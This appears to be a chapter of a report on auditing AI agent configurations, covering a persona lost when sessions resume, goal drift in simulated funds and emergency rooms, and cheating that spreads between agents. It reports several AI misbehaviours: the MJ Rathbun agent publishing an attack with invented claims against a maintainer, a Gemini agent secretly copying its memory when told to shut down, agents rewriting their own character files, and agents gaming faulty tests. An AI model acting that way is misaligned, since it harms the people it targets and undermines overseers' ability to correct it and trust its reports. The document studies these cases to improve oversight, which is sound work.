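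If the rate were 2% both times, the rule might still matter. The policy file could contain a second sentence with the same effect, so that removing either one changes nothing but removing both is disastrous. Two lines can also do harm only in combination. If together they lower the score by 3 points and neither has any effect alone, removing either restores all 3 points, so ablation would attribute the whole loss to each.

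Testing combinations of prompt lines quickly becomes impractical. *Arbiter* (2026) counted 1,490 lines in the Claude Code prompt, which makes about 1.1 million pairs. Even testing lines individually takes many runs. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a 2-point difference takes nine runs of a 500-problem benchmark, which implies about four runs for a 3-point difference. Removing each line in turn and testing at that precision would take nearly 3 million problem attempts. With a 5% false-alarm rate, about 75 of the lines would appear to matter even if none did.

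Anthropic's 3% drop could also be due to chance, because the company ran several evaluations and reports a drop in only one. It doesn't give the number of runs or say whether 3% means percentage points. Chance is less likely because the drop appeared with both models. Even without proof, removing the line was sensible because it was easy to do.

Deleting text also shortens the context, so researchers running an ablation can mistake the effect of length for the effect of content. *VibeMemBench* (2026) tested this on coding agents that received records of earlier sessions as memory. The researchers suspected that instructions inside some records were misleading the agents. In 62 cases with four attempts each, deleting the suspect lines increased successes per case by 0.60, but deleting the same number of other lines at random increased them by 0.48. Without the random deletions, the researchers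 might have blamed the instructions for a problem that came mostly from the length of the records.

An ablation can also miss an effect by measuring the wrong behavior. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), five Claude Code agents spent 30 hours in a simulated world without the file describing their character and with a much shorter system prompt. Their range of activities was not clearly different from that of agents with the full text. This doesn't show that a manufacturer's policy file is unnecessary, because agents with and without it could do a similar range of things and still differ in how often they break a particular rule.

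### A system prompt lost on resume

In February 2026, a software fault removed a much larger part of a prompt. An always-on personal agent called Paul ran on Claude Opus 4.5 through OpenClaw, an open-source harness. The harness periodically sent it a "heartbeat", an automatic prompt to check whether anything needed doing. When its user greeted it on the chat service Discord, the agent replied that it had no direct access to Discord and referred to Paul as someone else.

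Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, first tested whether repeated heartbeats had displaced the persona and found that they had not. In 46 tests with the persona in the system prompt throughout, including a word-for-word replay of the incident, the agent never failed in this way.

This happened because the software added the persona to the system prompt when it started a session but not when it resumed one, and it treated every message after the first as a resumption. Fraile Navarro confirmed this with a proxy, a program that copied the traffic between the harness and the API. In a two-turn session, the system prompt was 44,654 characters long in the first request and 27,478 in the second. The missing text included the persona and the instructions for heartbeats, but the conversation history was intact.

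The main experiment compared 40 sessions that received the persona only on the first turn with 20 that received it on every turn. The agent received the greeting from the original incident after 1 to 15 heartbeats. It failed in 37 of the 40 sessions, for example by treating Paul as a third party or not recognizing that the user was talking to it. It failed in none of the other 20. The number of heartbeats made little difference, since all ten sessions with a single heartbeat failed. Restoring the persona in time for the greeting prevented the failure in all ten sessions where Fraile Navarro tried it.

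The loss was not always visible. When a conversation with a person replaced the heartbeats, none of 20 sessions without the persona failed. When the user contradicted a failing agent, it returned to normal conversation in 13 of 37 cases. But in a follow-up, only 1 of 18 agents that had recovered this way identified itself as Paul when asked, compared with all 17 agents that still had the persona. Fraile Navarro revised the categories for these answers after coders disagreed, but the original categories gave a similar result (0 of 18 compared with 15 of 17).

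The messages that reached the user were also incomplete evidence, because OpenClaw's older delivery software removed a marker that the agent used to acknowledge heartbeats. Of the 37 failed replies, 9 would never have reached the user and 19 would have arrived without the marker that revealed the fault.

The study covers one model family and one software setup, and it measures which identity an agent adopts, not whether it obeys rules. Still, the same fault would remove a policy loaded in the same way. If the manufacturer's software added the rule about bank details only at the start of a session, the agent would handle every later email without it. The hash of the policy file on disk would still match the approved version every day.

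OpenClaw now sends the persona on every turn by default. According to Anthropic's command-line documentation, Claude Code now avoids the problem by saving the system prompt from the first request and reusing it after a resume. This can leave a resumed session with an outdated prompt. If the manufacturer strengthens its rule on Tuesday and resumes a session from Monday, the agent keeps Monday's wording until Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary. Claude Code also has a setting that rebuilds the prompt on every request instead.

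According to Anthropic's guide to sessions, Claude Code rereads its standard settings files at each launch, so a resumed session can run an old prompt with new settings. Some options from the original launch do not carry over. The permission mode, which affects which actions need approval, depends on how the user resumes. Resuming by session ID in a terminal generally restores the earlier mode, while picking the session from a list usually applies the mode a new session would have.

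### Logging the exact request

A copy of each request would have shown the new effort level, the length limit and that the persona was missing. It would also have contained the repeated instruction to delete reasoning. A copy of the prompt saved earlier in the process is less reliable. OpenClaw's *System prompt* documentation warns that its saved prompts can differ from what OpenAI receives, because Codex may add project instructions, memories and other text afterwards.

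Claude Code can log full requests and responses, but an administrator has to turn this on. One option puts the text in ordinary log entries and by default cuts it off at 60 kilobytes. The prompt that *Arbiter* extracted has about 78,000 characters, so it alone would exceed the limit. Claude Code also redacts the model's earlier reasoning from these entries. The other option saves each complete request to a file. A project's settings can switch off log export unless an administrator has locked it. Anthropic's guide allows this lock, and an organization that plans to use the logs as evidence should apply it.

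Complete requests take a lot of space because each one repeats the history. If the fixed text takes 80 kilobytes and each step adds 4, then 100 steps produce about 28 megabytes of requests but only 480 kilobytes of distinct text. A deployer could store each piece of text once and record its hash with every request that used it. The system prompt hash would then have differed between Paul's first and second requests, although the persona file had not changed.

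Logging each request would also show when the model changes within a task. InfoQ reported user complaints that Claude Code delegated some work to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than expected, and that only detailed logs revealed this. A record that names only Opus would be incomplete for such a session.

A proxy outside the harness gives stronger evidence than the harness's own log, because a fault in the harness could affect both its requests and its log of them. Neither can capture what the provider does after the request arrives, such as OpenAI's addition of its own system message, so a deployer still relies on the provider to report those steps. The manufacturer could also set the proxy to block any request from the payments agent that lacks the rule about bank details, which would stop the agent from paying anyone without that rule in its context.

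## A configuration the agent can rewrite: the MJ Rathbun incident

A proxy that checks every request for the rule about bank details would also catch an agent that had deleted the rule, which some harnesses allow. OpenClaw, the harness Paul ran on, keeps a description of an agent's character in a file called `SOUL.md`, which it loads in every session and which the agent can edit. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent publicly attacked a volunteer programmer. Its `SOUL.md` differed from OpenClaw's default, and nobody has been able to establish who changed it.

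### The rejection and the attack

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. He describes the incident in a series of posts beginning with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, proposed a small change to make matplotlib faster. Shambaugh had written up that task as practice for new contributors, and the project required a human who could show that they understood any new code, so he closed the proposal.

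Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a short note named after Shambaugh's post, quotes the reply in which the agent told Shambaugh to "Judge the code, not the coder" and linked to a blog post dated February 11. In that post, of about 1,100 words, the agent accused Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity, used his own record of speed improvements to call him a hypocrite, and presented invented details as fact. In a second post the agent listed lessons from the episode, including "Fight back". It later apologized and kept proposing code to other projects.

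Six days after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. Shambaugh reports that the operator described the agent as a social experiment in fixing scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything it did. The operator claimed to have supervised it very little. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but did not explain why the agent kept running for six days afterwards.

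### The character file

The operator also released the agent's `SOUL.md`. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) prints OpenClaw's default version, so the two can be compared.

| Default file | MJ Rathbun's file |
|---|---|
| "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." | "You're not a chatbot. You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" |
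| "Have opinions." | "Have strong opinions." |
| "When in doubt, ask before acting externally." | No equivalent |
| A warning to be careful with emails, tweets and anything public | No equivalent |
| No equivalent | "Don't stand down. If you're right, **you're right**!" |
| No equivalent | "Champion Free Speech." |

MJ Rathbun's file also had a section called "The Only Real Rule". Under this rule, the agent was not to be "an asshole" or leak private information, and everything else was "fair game". Like the default, the file ended with an invitation for the agent to update it and a request to tell the user about any change.

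Shambaugh's commentary concentrates on the combative lines in the released file, but the default lines missing from it may matter as much. One of these told the agent to ask before acting publicly, which applies quite directly to a blog post about a named person. Someone who read only the released file would not know that the default included this instruction. Wilson and colleagues print the default from an April release, so the February wording may have been slightly different, although the lines that Shambaugh quoted in February match the April version.

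### What nobody could establish afterwards

The operator did not know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" entered the file or took their final form. Early on, the agent had spent time reading Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, and could have added them then.

The lines may not have been in the file on February 11. The operator released the file after the agent had run for six more days with an open invitation to edit it. The agent had just published "Fight back" as a lesson and could have added "Don't stand down" to the file afterwards, which would make the line a result of the attack rather than a cause. Nothing shows that this happened, but a single undated copy can't rule it out. The agent also published a copy of the file, which matched the operator's but lacked the last several lines.

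Because the operator rotated models, nobody outside knows which one wrote the attack. Shambaugh had asked for the model's name in his first post.

The operator's instructions are also uncertain. The operator said that their only reaction to the criticism was to tell the agent to "act more professional". But in a comment that Shambaugh quotes, the agent mentioned guidance to "work out issues with maintainers" and not to waste tokens arguing. Both accounts could be accurate if the guidance came later. The comment is unreliable anyway, because the agent also claimed in it to have deployed itself. The operator's statement appeared on the agent's blog, so its author controlled the blog, but no log of private messages supports the statement.

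### Shambaugh's odds

Shambaugh set out four ways the attack could have come about and put odds on them, with one figure for the first two together.

| Explanation | Odds | Evidence he gives for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted alone, and the operator had written the combative file | 75%, together with the next row | Misspellings and a human voice in some lines; the operator's interest in a social experiment |
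| The agent acted alone, and had rewritten the file itself | 75%, together with the row above | Other lines in a typical AI style; the invitation to edit; time spent on Moltbook |
| The operator ordered the attack or approved it | 20% | An anonymous account that nobody can verify; the operator's access to the agent throughout; the six-day delay |
| A person wrote the attack while posing as an agent | 5% | No earlier attack of this kind; an estimate that people posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity |

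He thinks the likeliest story falls between the first two, with the operator supplying several lines and the agent adding or changing others.

There is strong evidence that a human did not write the attack. GitHub records show that the account was active day and night for 59 hours, and the attack came eight hours into that period. The agent produced long, researched posts faster than a person could have written them by hand. The operator's statement had spelling errors, wandered more than the agent's posts, and used curly apostrophes where the posts used straight ones.

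Very little of this helps to separate an autonomous attack from a directed one. Shambaugh's estimates of 75% for autonomy and 20% for direction imply that autonomy is 3.75 times as likely, and evidence should change that ratio only if it is more probable under one explanation than under the other. An agent that had received a single private message asking for a rebuttal would have left the same 59 hours of activity, in the same prose. The operator's denial, the apology, and the absence of attacks on anyone else bear on the question more directly, but an operator who had ordered the attack would have good reason to deny it and could have ordered the apology as well. The 5% is therefore much better supported than the split between 75% and 20%. Willison was also undecided at the time. He thought an OpenClaw agent might do this unprompted, but that prompting one to do it would be trivial.

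Shambaugh argues that the answer changes little for victims, because personalized harassment is now easy either way. But it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use the file as evidence of how the operator governed the agent. If the operator wrote the combative lines, the file records the operator's choice. If the agent wrote them, the file shows that the operator gave the agent write access and didn't check the results. If the operator ordered the attack, the instruction that mattered was a chat message, and the file might have had no influence.

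### Prediction or hindsight

Shambaugh had equally plausible explanations for the attack before and after he saw the agent's file. Working from the default file, he suggested that the agent had taken the rejection of its code as an attack on its goal of being helpful, and he pointed out that an indignant post is certainly resourceful and opinionated. A few days later, when the agent's actual file was public, he found it easy to see how an agent with those instructions would write a rant about someone who had rejected its code. Because the attack can be explained from either file, these explanations do not show that the combative lines in the actual file made the difference. The "Only Real Rule" in that file would also have explained the agent's behavior if it had politely thanked him instead.

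There is reasonable evidence that a character file changes an agent's tone. Wilson and colleagues ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. Four differed from a control agent only in `SOUL.md`. The one with a contrarian file used about 33 phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences, compared with 11 for the control. When the researchers kept the default file and changed the model, the figure ranged from 14 to 20, so the unknown model in the MJ Rathbun incident matters too.

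The study ran only one agent per file, so it can't separate the file's effect from ordinary variation between runs. Its list of disagreement phrases includes "but" and "however", which can also appear in sentences that express no disagreement. It also measured wording rather than actions, and an agent that contradicts people three times as often may be no more likely to publish an attack on one of them.

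No published experiment appears to have rerun MJ Rathbun's actual file. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a simulation inspired by the incident, but it involves a shutdown rather than a rejection. The agent, a Gemini model, was instructed to comply gracefully if the operator shut it down. When the operator asked it to wrap up its work, it copied its memory files to a public repository. When told to remove the copy, it made a secret one. The paper describes this as a single case and gives no rate, so it can't show how often a rejected agent retaliates.

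A proper test would put an agent in a simulated GitHub project, with a blog it can publish to and the operator's standing instructions to blog often and answer comments without asking. A maintainer would then close its proposal in the words Shambaugh used. The researchers would need at least four versions of the file:

- the default
- the released file
- the released file without the two disputed lines
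- the released file with the default's instruction to ask first put back

They would have to repeat all of this on each model the operator might have used, and decide in advance what counts as an attack. They should also change the names, because newer models' training data may include accounts of the incident.

The number of runs needed is a serious obstacle. Lynch and colleagues used 20 runs per model for their main scenarios, which is enough to show that a behavior recurs. But if none of 20 runs produced an attack, the true rate could still be as high as 16%. To distinguish a rate of 5% from a rate of 1% with reasonable reliability, the researchers would need about 280 runs of each version on each model, or more than 3,300 runs for four versions and three models.

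Even a low rate of retaliation could make the attack unsurprising. An agent that retaliated after 5% of rejections would more likely than not have attacked someone by its 14th rejection. MJ Rathbun's job was to propose changes to other people's projects, so it could have faced many rejections.

### Configurations that change in use

An agent that can edit its own files changes its configuration as it works. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, writes this as

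$$x_{t+1} = M(x_t, u_t, e_t, a_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the agent's state at time $t$, including its self-description and memory, $u_t$ is the task, $e_t$ is what comes back from the environment, $a_t$ is the agent's action, and $M$ is whatever process updates the state. A perfect record from launch day gives $x_0$. To work out the configuration a month later, an investigator would also need everything the agent had read and done in between, which for MJ Rathbun included an unknown amount of Moltbook.

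Agents do edit the files that define their character. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that how often OpenClaw agents on Moltbook edited `SOUL.md` varied widely by model. Less capable models read the forum without changing anything, while MiniMax-M2.1 made edits especially often. A starting file with strong safety instructions made edits much less common. These findings make it credible that self-editing explains MJ Rathbun's file, but they don't show that it occurred. Wilson and colleagues cite the incident as a documented case of personality drift, which is a stronger claim than Shambaugh's evidence supports.

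`SOUL.md` is one of several such files. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) lists others that OpenClaw loads, which contain operating instructions, notes on tools and the agent's name. It also says that agents can modify their configuration. By default, OpenClaw cuts off any file after 20,000 characters, so if an agent keeps adding to a file, the version on disk may eventually contain rules that the model never receives.

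Long-term memory can have the same effect as an edited policy. Unlike the context of a single long task, it carries over into later sessions. Suppose the payments agent records in its memory that a manager was annoyed by a question about a small invoice. Every later session could then begin with a reason not to ask the finance team, even though nobody has changed the policy file.

Tallam tested whether restoring a self-description also restores behavior. A small agent running on GPT-4.1 mini began with a careful self-description. Tallam replaced it with a decisive one, let the agent build up memories, and then put the original back. Another model scored how decisive the agent's answers were on five tasks, one of which involved a suspicious payment. The score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 with the edited description and memories, and 5.4 after the original returned. So

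$$\frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68$$

or about two thirds of the change, remained. Five tasks and one small model are thin evidence. The design also leaves the cause open, because the memories came from users who had asked for speed and confidence. An agent that never had the edited description might have stored the same requests and changed in the same way. But whatever the cause, an auditor who compared the restored file with the approved one would have found a perfect match and an agent that behaved differently.

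*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how memory affects 18 models. Each model received a system prompt containing an average of ten stored facts about a user, then a question it should have answered without some of them. In one set of questions, facts from an unrelated part of the user's life distorted the answer in a median of 53% of cases. In another set, which called for objective answers, the model deferred to the user's stored beliefs in a median of 97% of cases.

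Those rates are weak evidence about everyday use, because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. They also tested chat assistants, not agents with tools. Still, the results show that a few accurate, harmless-looking notes can change a model's answers to unrelated questions. An auditor who checks the payments agent's memory for false or malicious entries could therefore miss the entries that change its behavior.

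### What a version history would add

Before the operator appeared, Shambaugh had asked for the history of the `SOUL.md` file, but the operator released only one version. The history would have shown whether the file contained "Don't stand down" on February 11, and when the instruction to ask first disappeared, if it had ever been there.

OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* documentation recommends keeping workspace files in a private Git repository, and new workspaces become repositories automatically if Git is installed. But a repository records only the versions that somebody commits to it. If the operator had saved one version at launch and another after the attack, the history would show what changed but not when in the intervening weeks it changed.

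Authorship is harder to record than dates. Git stores a name with each version, but it takes that name from a setting on the computer, so an agent working there can save versions under the operator's name. The operator could sign their own versions with a cryptographic key that the agent can't read. Copying each version to a server outside the operator's control would also make it difficult to backdate one later.

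The agent's session transcripts, which OpenClaw stores separately from the workspace, would provide a second check. An edit by the agent should appear in a transcript as a tool call, while an edit the operator made by hand to the workspace files in OpenClaw's control panel would not. If the operator told the agent to toughen up its character and the agent chose the words, the Git history would name the agent as the author, but the transcript should also show the operator's request.

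The file's request that the agent report its own edits is a weak substitute. Shambaugh takes it as slight evidence that the operator wrote the lines, since otherwise the agent would have told the operator about them. But agents often ignore such instructions, as Claude Code did for about a third of the functions in McMillan's tests, and an operator who rarely read the agent's messages could easily have missed a notice.

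The manufacturer can avoid most of these problems with its payments agent by making the policy file read-only, as Wilson and colleagues did with `SOUL.md` in their experiment. The memory has to stay writable to be useful. The manufacturer could save a new version of it after every change and record which session and model made the change. It could also have someone in finance approve any entry that mentions bank details or confirmations before the agent can load it.

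## Change during a long task: agents managing a simulated fund

The payments agent may handle the last invoice of a long session differently from the first, even if nobody changes its policy file or memory, because every email and tool result adds to its context. Change like this, with weights and instructions held constant, is called drift. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured it in a simulated investment fund.

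### A fund with two possible goals

The agent managed a portfolio for a fictional firm, Apex Capital. Its system prompt told it either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. At each step, which represented one quarter, it received a budget, forecasts and news, then bought and sold stocks. The researchers chose the stocks so that the two goals required different purchases. For 30 steps, the agent received emails and news articles that favored the other goal but contained no order to adopt it. For example, an agent told to maximize profits might read complaints about pollution and, once it switched goals, articles praising the change.

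The drift score compares $\phi$, the share of the available budget that the agent invested in line with its stated goal, between runs with and without this pressure:

$$GD = \max(0,\ \phi_{\text{baseline}} - \phi_{\text{pressure}})$$

If the agent invests 80% of its budget in the right stocks without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

All four models drifted. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o above 0.9, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Drift fell significantly for every model when the prompt also called the stated goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the alternative.

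Changing goals partway through was harder. In another test, the agent had to pursue profits until the fund reached a certain size, then switch to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of the profit phase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks after the switch in all 240 runs, some of which had a profit phase of 64 steps and over 90,000 tokens. The agents were generally worse at selling their old stocks than at choosing new ones.

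### Taking over a drifted history

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with seven newer model variants and the more explicit prompt. They measured drift at each step $t$, so that an agent could return to zero after a lapse:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{A_t - M_t}{B_t}$$

Here $A_t$ is the amount invested in line with the stated goal, $M_t$ is the amount invested against it, and $B_t$ is the total budget. If the agent puts $8 million of a $10 million budget into stocks that fit the goal and $2 million into stocks that conflict with it, drift is 0.2. If the amounts are reversed, drift is 0.8.

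Under 30 steps of pressure to abandon the profit goal, all seven variants showed little or no drift. Each had only ten runs, so a variant that drifts in as many as a quarter of runs could still have produced this result by chance.

The researchers then took a 30-step history in which GPT-4o mini had drifted towards clean stocks and had each newer model continue it for ten steps, with the system prompt still setting the profit goal. They also tried histories in which GPT-4o mini had pursued low emissions as a temporary goal for 16 or 32 steps and then worked for ten more steps after it should have switched to profits. The table shows which models consistently kept to the profit goal or fully returned to it within ten steps.

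| Model | Pressure, own history | Takeover under pressure | Takeover, 16-step temporary goal | Takeover, 32-step temporary goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | No | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Yes | No | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | No | No | No |
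| Qwen3-235B | Yes | No | No | No |

The "no" results include quite different behavior. After the takeover under pressure, Qwen3-235B and standard Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the profit goal. After the 32-step temporary goal, most models recognized that they should now pursue profits and bought profitable stocks, but did not sell the clean stocks they had inherited. In one run, Qwen3-235B called two holdings a drag on returns but kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders".

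Some of the measured drift therefore came from the portfolio itself, because the old stocks counted against the new model until it sold them. GPT-5-mini recovered consistently from the takeover under pressure only when the prompt was explicit that the budget included existing investments. All the takeovers under pressure used the same GPT-4o mini run, so another drifted history might give different results.

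The effect was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages and deaths pushed it to treat the sickest first. When models took over under pressure, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue is easier than managing a fund.

### Why the same configuration gives both results

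Each newer model had the same weights and prompt in both tests under pressure, but a different history. When it started the simulation itself, it bought profitable stocks at the first step. Each later purchase added another example of following the goal, so continuing the pattern and following the prompt led to the same action. When it took over from GPT-4o mini, its history contained a long series of purchases that served the wrong goal, presented as its own, so continuing the pattern conflicted with the prompt.

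This also means that one mistake can lead to others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the payments agent skips a confirmation 1% of the time if it has not yet skipped one in the session, and 50% of the time once it has. If 50 invoices need confirmation and the agent starts a new session for each, it will skip 0.5 confirmations on average. If it handles all 50 in one session, it will skip about 5.6 on average, or 11%. The manufacturer's configuration file would be the same in both cases unless it recorded when sessions end.

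An agent that resists drift in one task may still drift in another. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which coding agents were given a rule in a file that the harness loaded into the system prompt, while comments in the code argued against the rule. When the rule favored speed and the comments favored security, the violation rate of GPT-5 mini, which had resisted drift in the simulated fund, rose from 0% to 100% by the ninth of 12 tasks. It showed little drift when the rule favored security and the comments favored speed. The agents usually drifted towards security and privacy, which suggests that values from training influenced the direction. Because the persuasive comments accumulated during the session, the experiment does not show how much of the increase came from session length alone.

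Several strong models did not continue a pattern of harmful actions in a different test. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) showed 17 models three harmful past actions and asked for the next one. Under a neutral prompt, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose a harmful action in none of 100 scenarios, although rewording the prompt could change this drastically. Three plainly harmful actions may be easier to reject than 30 quarters of reasonable-looking investments.

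Current models still have trouble with inherited work. In Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, five leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, passed 97% of the tasks they started themselves but only 81% when they took over a session in which a weaker model had cheated or made a false record. Takeover pass rates ranged from 98% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Claude Opus 5.5. The leading models failed 56 of 165 takeovers of coding tasks, and in 44 of those the cheat was still in the final code, often after the model had pointed it out. To pass, a model had to find and repair another model's mistake, so these failures don't show that the new model would cheat on its next task.

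### Testing three explanations

One explanation is that the instructions become a small part of a long context. When a model computes its next token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, and the weights add up to 1. If the model spread attention evenly, a 500-token policy would receive 10% of it in a 5,000-token context and 0.5% in a 100,000-token context. Real models don't spread attention evenly, but *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) reports a causal experiment that supports the idea that declining attention causes drift. Increasing attention to an instruction also made models follow it more, although they began to repeat its text. Li and colleagues had proposed this explanation in 2024 after observing drift within eight rounds of conversation, according to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026).

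Context length alone seems to explain little of the drift in the simulated fund. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary-goal phase with one token repeated to the same length, drift was much lower in nearly every case. But a repeated token is unusually easy to ignore. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested 12 models on more realistic material, a long debugging session. One model, Mistral Large 3, obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it included a required incident number every time.

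For two other models, Gamage compared adding long descriptions of cloud tools with adding neutral descriptions of similar length. The content of the tool descriptions accounted for 62% to 100% of the extra violations, and their length for the rest. Restating the rules early enough restored compliance. The rules concerned only formatting, and the model read them in a file during the conversation, so models may obey bans in a system prompt for longer.

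If the payments agent behaved the same way, it might keep putting a purchase order number in every email but stop following the ban on unconfirmed payments. An auditor who checked only for the order number would find no violations.

There is stronger evidence that models continue patterns in their own history. To test this, Arike and colleagues replaced the agent's earlier outputs with random text, and drift scores rose as the amount of random text increased. However, an agent that copied the random text could not trade and would get the maximum drift score, so the test measures more than a change of goal. Most of the correlations with drift in the original experiment were also not statistically significant.

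The takeover experiments are more convincing, and so is a test in which Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt from profits to emissions after 15 steps. Standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B consistently failed to adopt the new goal, even though they had produced their histories themselves. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched when it could reason first. A log would have recorded the new goal in the prompt while some agents were still pursuing the old one.

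How well a model obeyed its system prompt in general did not predict how well it resisted drift. Qwen3-235B usually followed the system prompt when a user message directly contradicted it, but it continued drifted behavior that was already in its history. The Gemini models mostly followed the user's message in that test, yet they changed goals without difficulty when the system prompt changed.

The third explanation is that rules disappear when the harness summarizes a long conversation to make room. Such summarizing is routine in many harnesses, unlike the Claude Code fault that deleted reasoning. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested this explanation on software tasks whose first user message contained three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93. Claude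 Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73, even though the harness had instructed the models to include constraints that should persist.

They also examined 44 real coding sessions. The next summary omitted 6% of users' feature requests, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a project's purpose by rereading its files, but it may be unable to recover an instruction that the user gave only in conversation.

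These results show that summaries lose rules, but not that the loss causes violations. In the software tasks, cheating began before the first summary, so missing rules cannot explain why it started. The harness also kept the system prompt when it replaced the conversation with a summary, so the manufacturer's rule about bank details would survive, but a manager's request not to pay a particular supplier this week might be lost.

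### Whether drift levels off

It may seem that an agent must get steadily worse as its context grows. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift instead settles at a stable level. They compared three open-weight models with GPT-4.1 at each turn of a conversation, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of token probabilities differ. Their model of the divergence $D_t$ is

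$$D_{t+1} = D_t + a + bD_t + \eta_t$$

where $a$ pushes drift up, a negative $b$ pulls it back more strongly as it grows, and $\eta_t$ is random noise. Drift stops changing on average at $D^* = -a/b$.

With $a = 4$, $b = -0.5$ and no noise, a divergence that starts at zero goes to 4, 6, 7 and 7.5, approaching 8. If it reached 12, it would fall back to 10 and then 9. If a single reminder of the goal lowers it from 8 to 5, it climbs back to 6.5 and 7.25 on the next two turns, so the effect soon wears off. A reminder that subtracts 1 on every turn reduces $a$ to 3, which lowers the stable level to 6.

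In simulated customer service conversations, where the tested models played the customers, average divergence fell by 6% to 12% when the researchers restated the goal at turns 4 and 7. Another model's ratings of how well the responses fitted the goal rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. The evidence that reminders lower the level at which divergence stabilizes is less consistent. In a separate writing task, reminders raised the estimated level for Llama 3.1 70B from 14.8 to 15.7.

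The fitted values of $b$ are also weak evidence of a force that pulls drift back. If each turn's divergence were independent of the last and varied around a fixed average, an unusually high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and the fit would give a $b$ of about −1 even without such a force. Five of the six published estimates lie between −0.96 and −1.43. The sixth, −2.44, would make each deviation from the stable level 1.44 times as large as the previous one, so drift would swing more and more widely.

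The data show no steady increase over about eight to ten turns. The fund's sessions are much longer, and the tested models were small and are now old. GPT-4.1 also read the same conversation, so the comparison would miss any drift that affected both models equally. Drift could also level off at an unacceptable rate, as in the coding experiment, where GPT-5 mini's violation rate reached 100% and could not rise further.

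### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent's context can also include other agents' work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade tailoring code to particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone.

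In teams of 4 or 16, agents could read code that their teammates had submitted in earlier rounds. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This gap may overstate the effect of seeing a cheat, because teammates worked on the same problem and some problems may have been easier to cheat on. When Vaid controlled what the record contained, adding one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%.

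The 44% reflects another influence, a sentence in the instructions that said the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of the 68 single agents given that sentence and no teammates' work to read, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. A record of the instructions would include this sentence, but not the teammate's code that raised the rate to 96%.

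Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came before a cheat was accepted. When the record did not label a teammate's cheat as accepted or rejected, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the record labeled a cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning.

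The effect depended on the model and on what remained in the context. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Of the Luna agents that had seen one, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% of the time if it had not. In networks of 256 agents, where no submission was labeled "accepted", 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

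If the manufacturer ran several payments agents with a shared log, one entry marking an unconfirmed payment "approved" could influence the other agents in the same way. Every agent's configuration would be unchanged, so an investigator would need to know which entries each agent had read before it acted.

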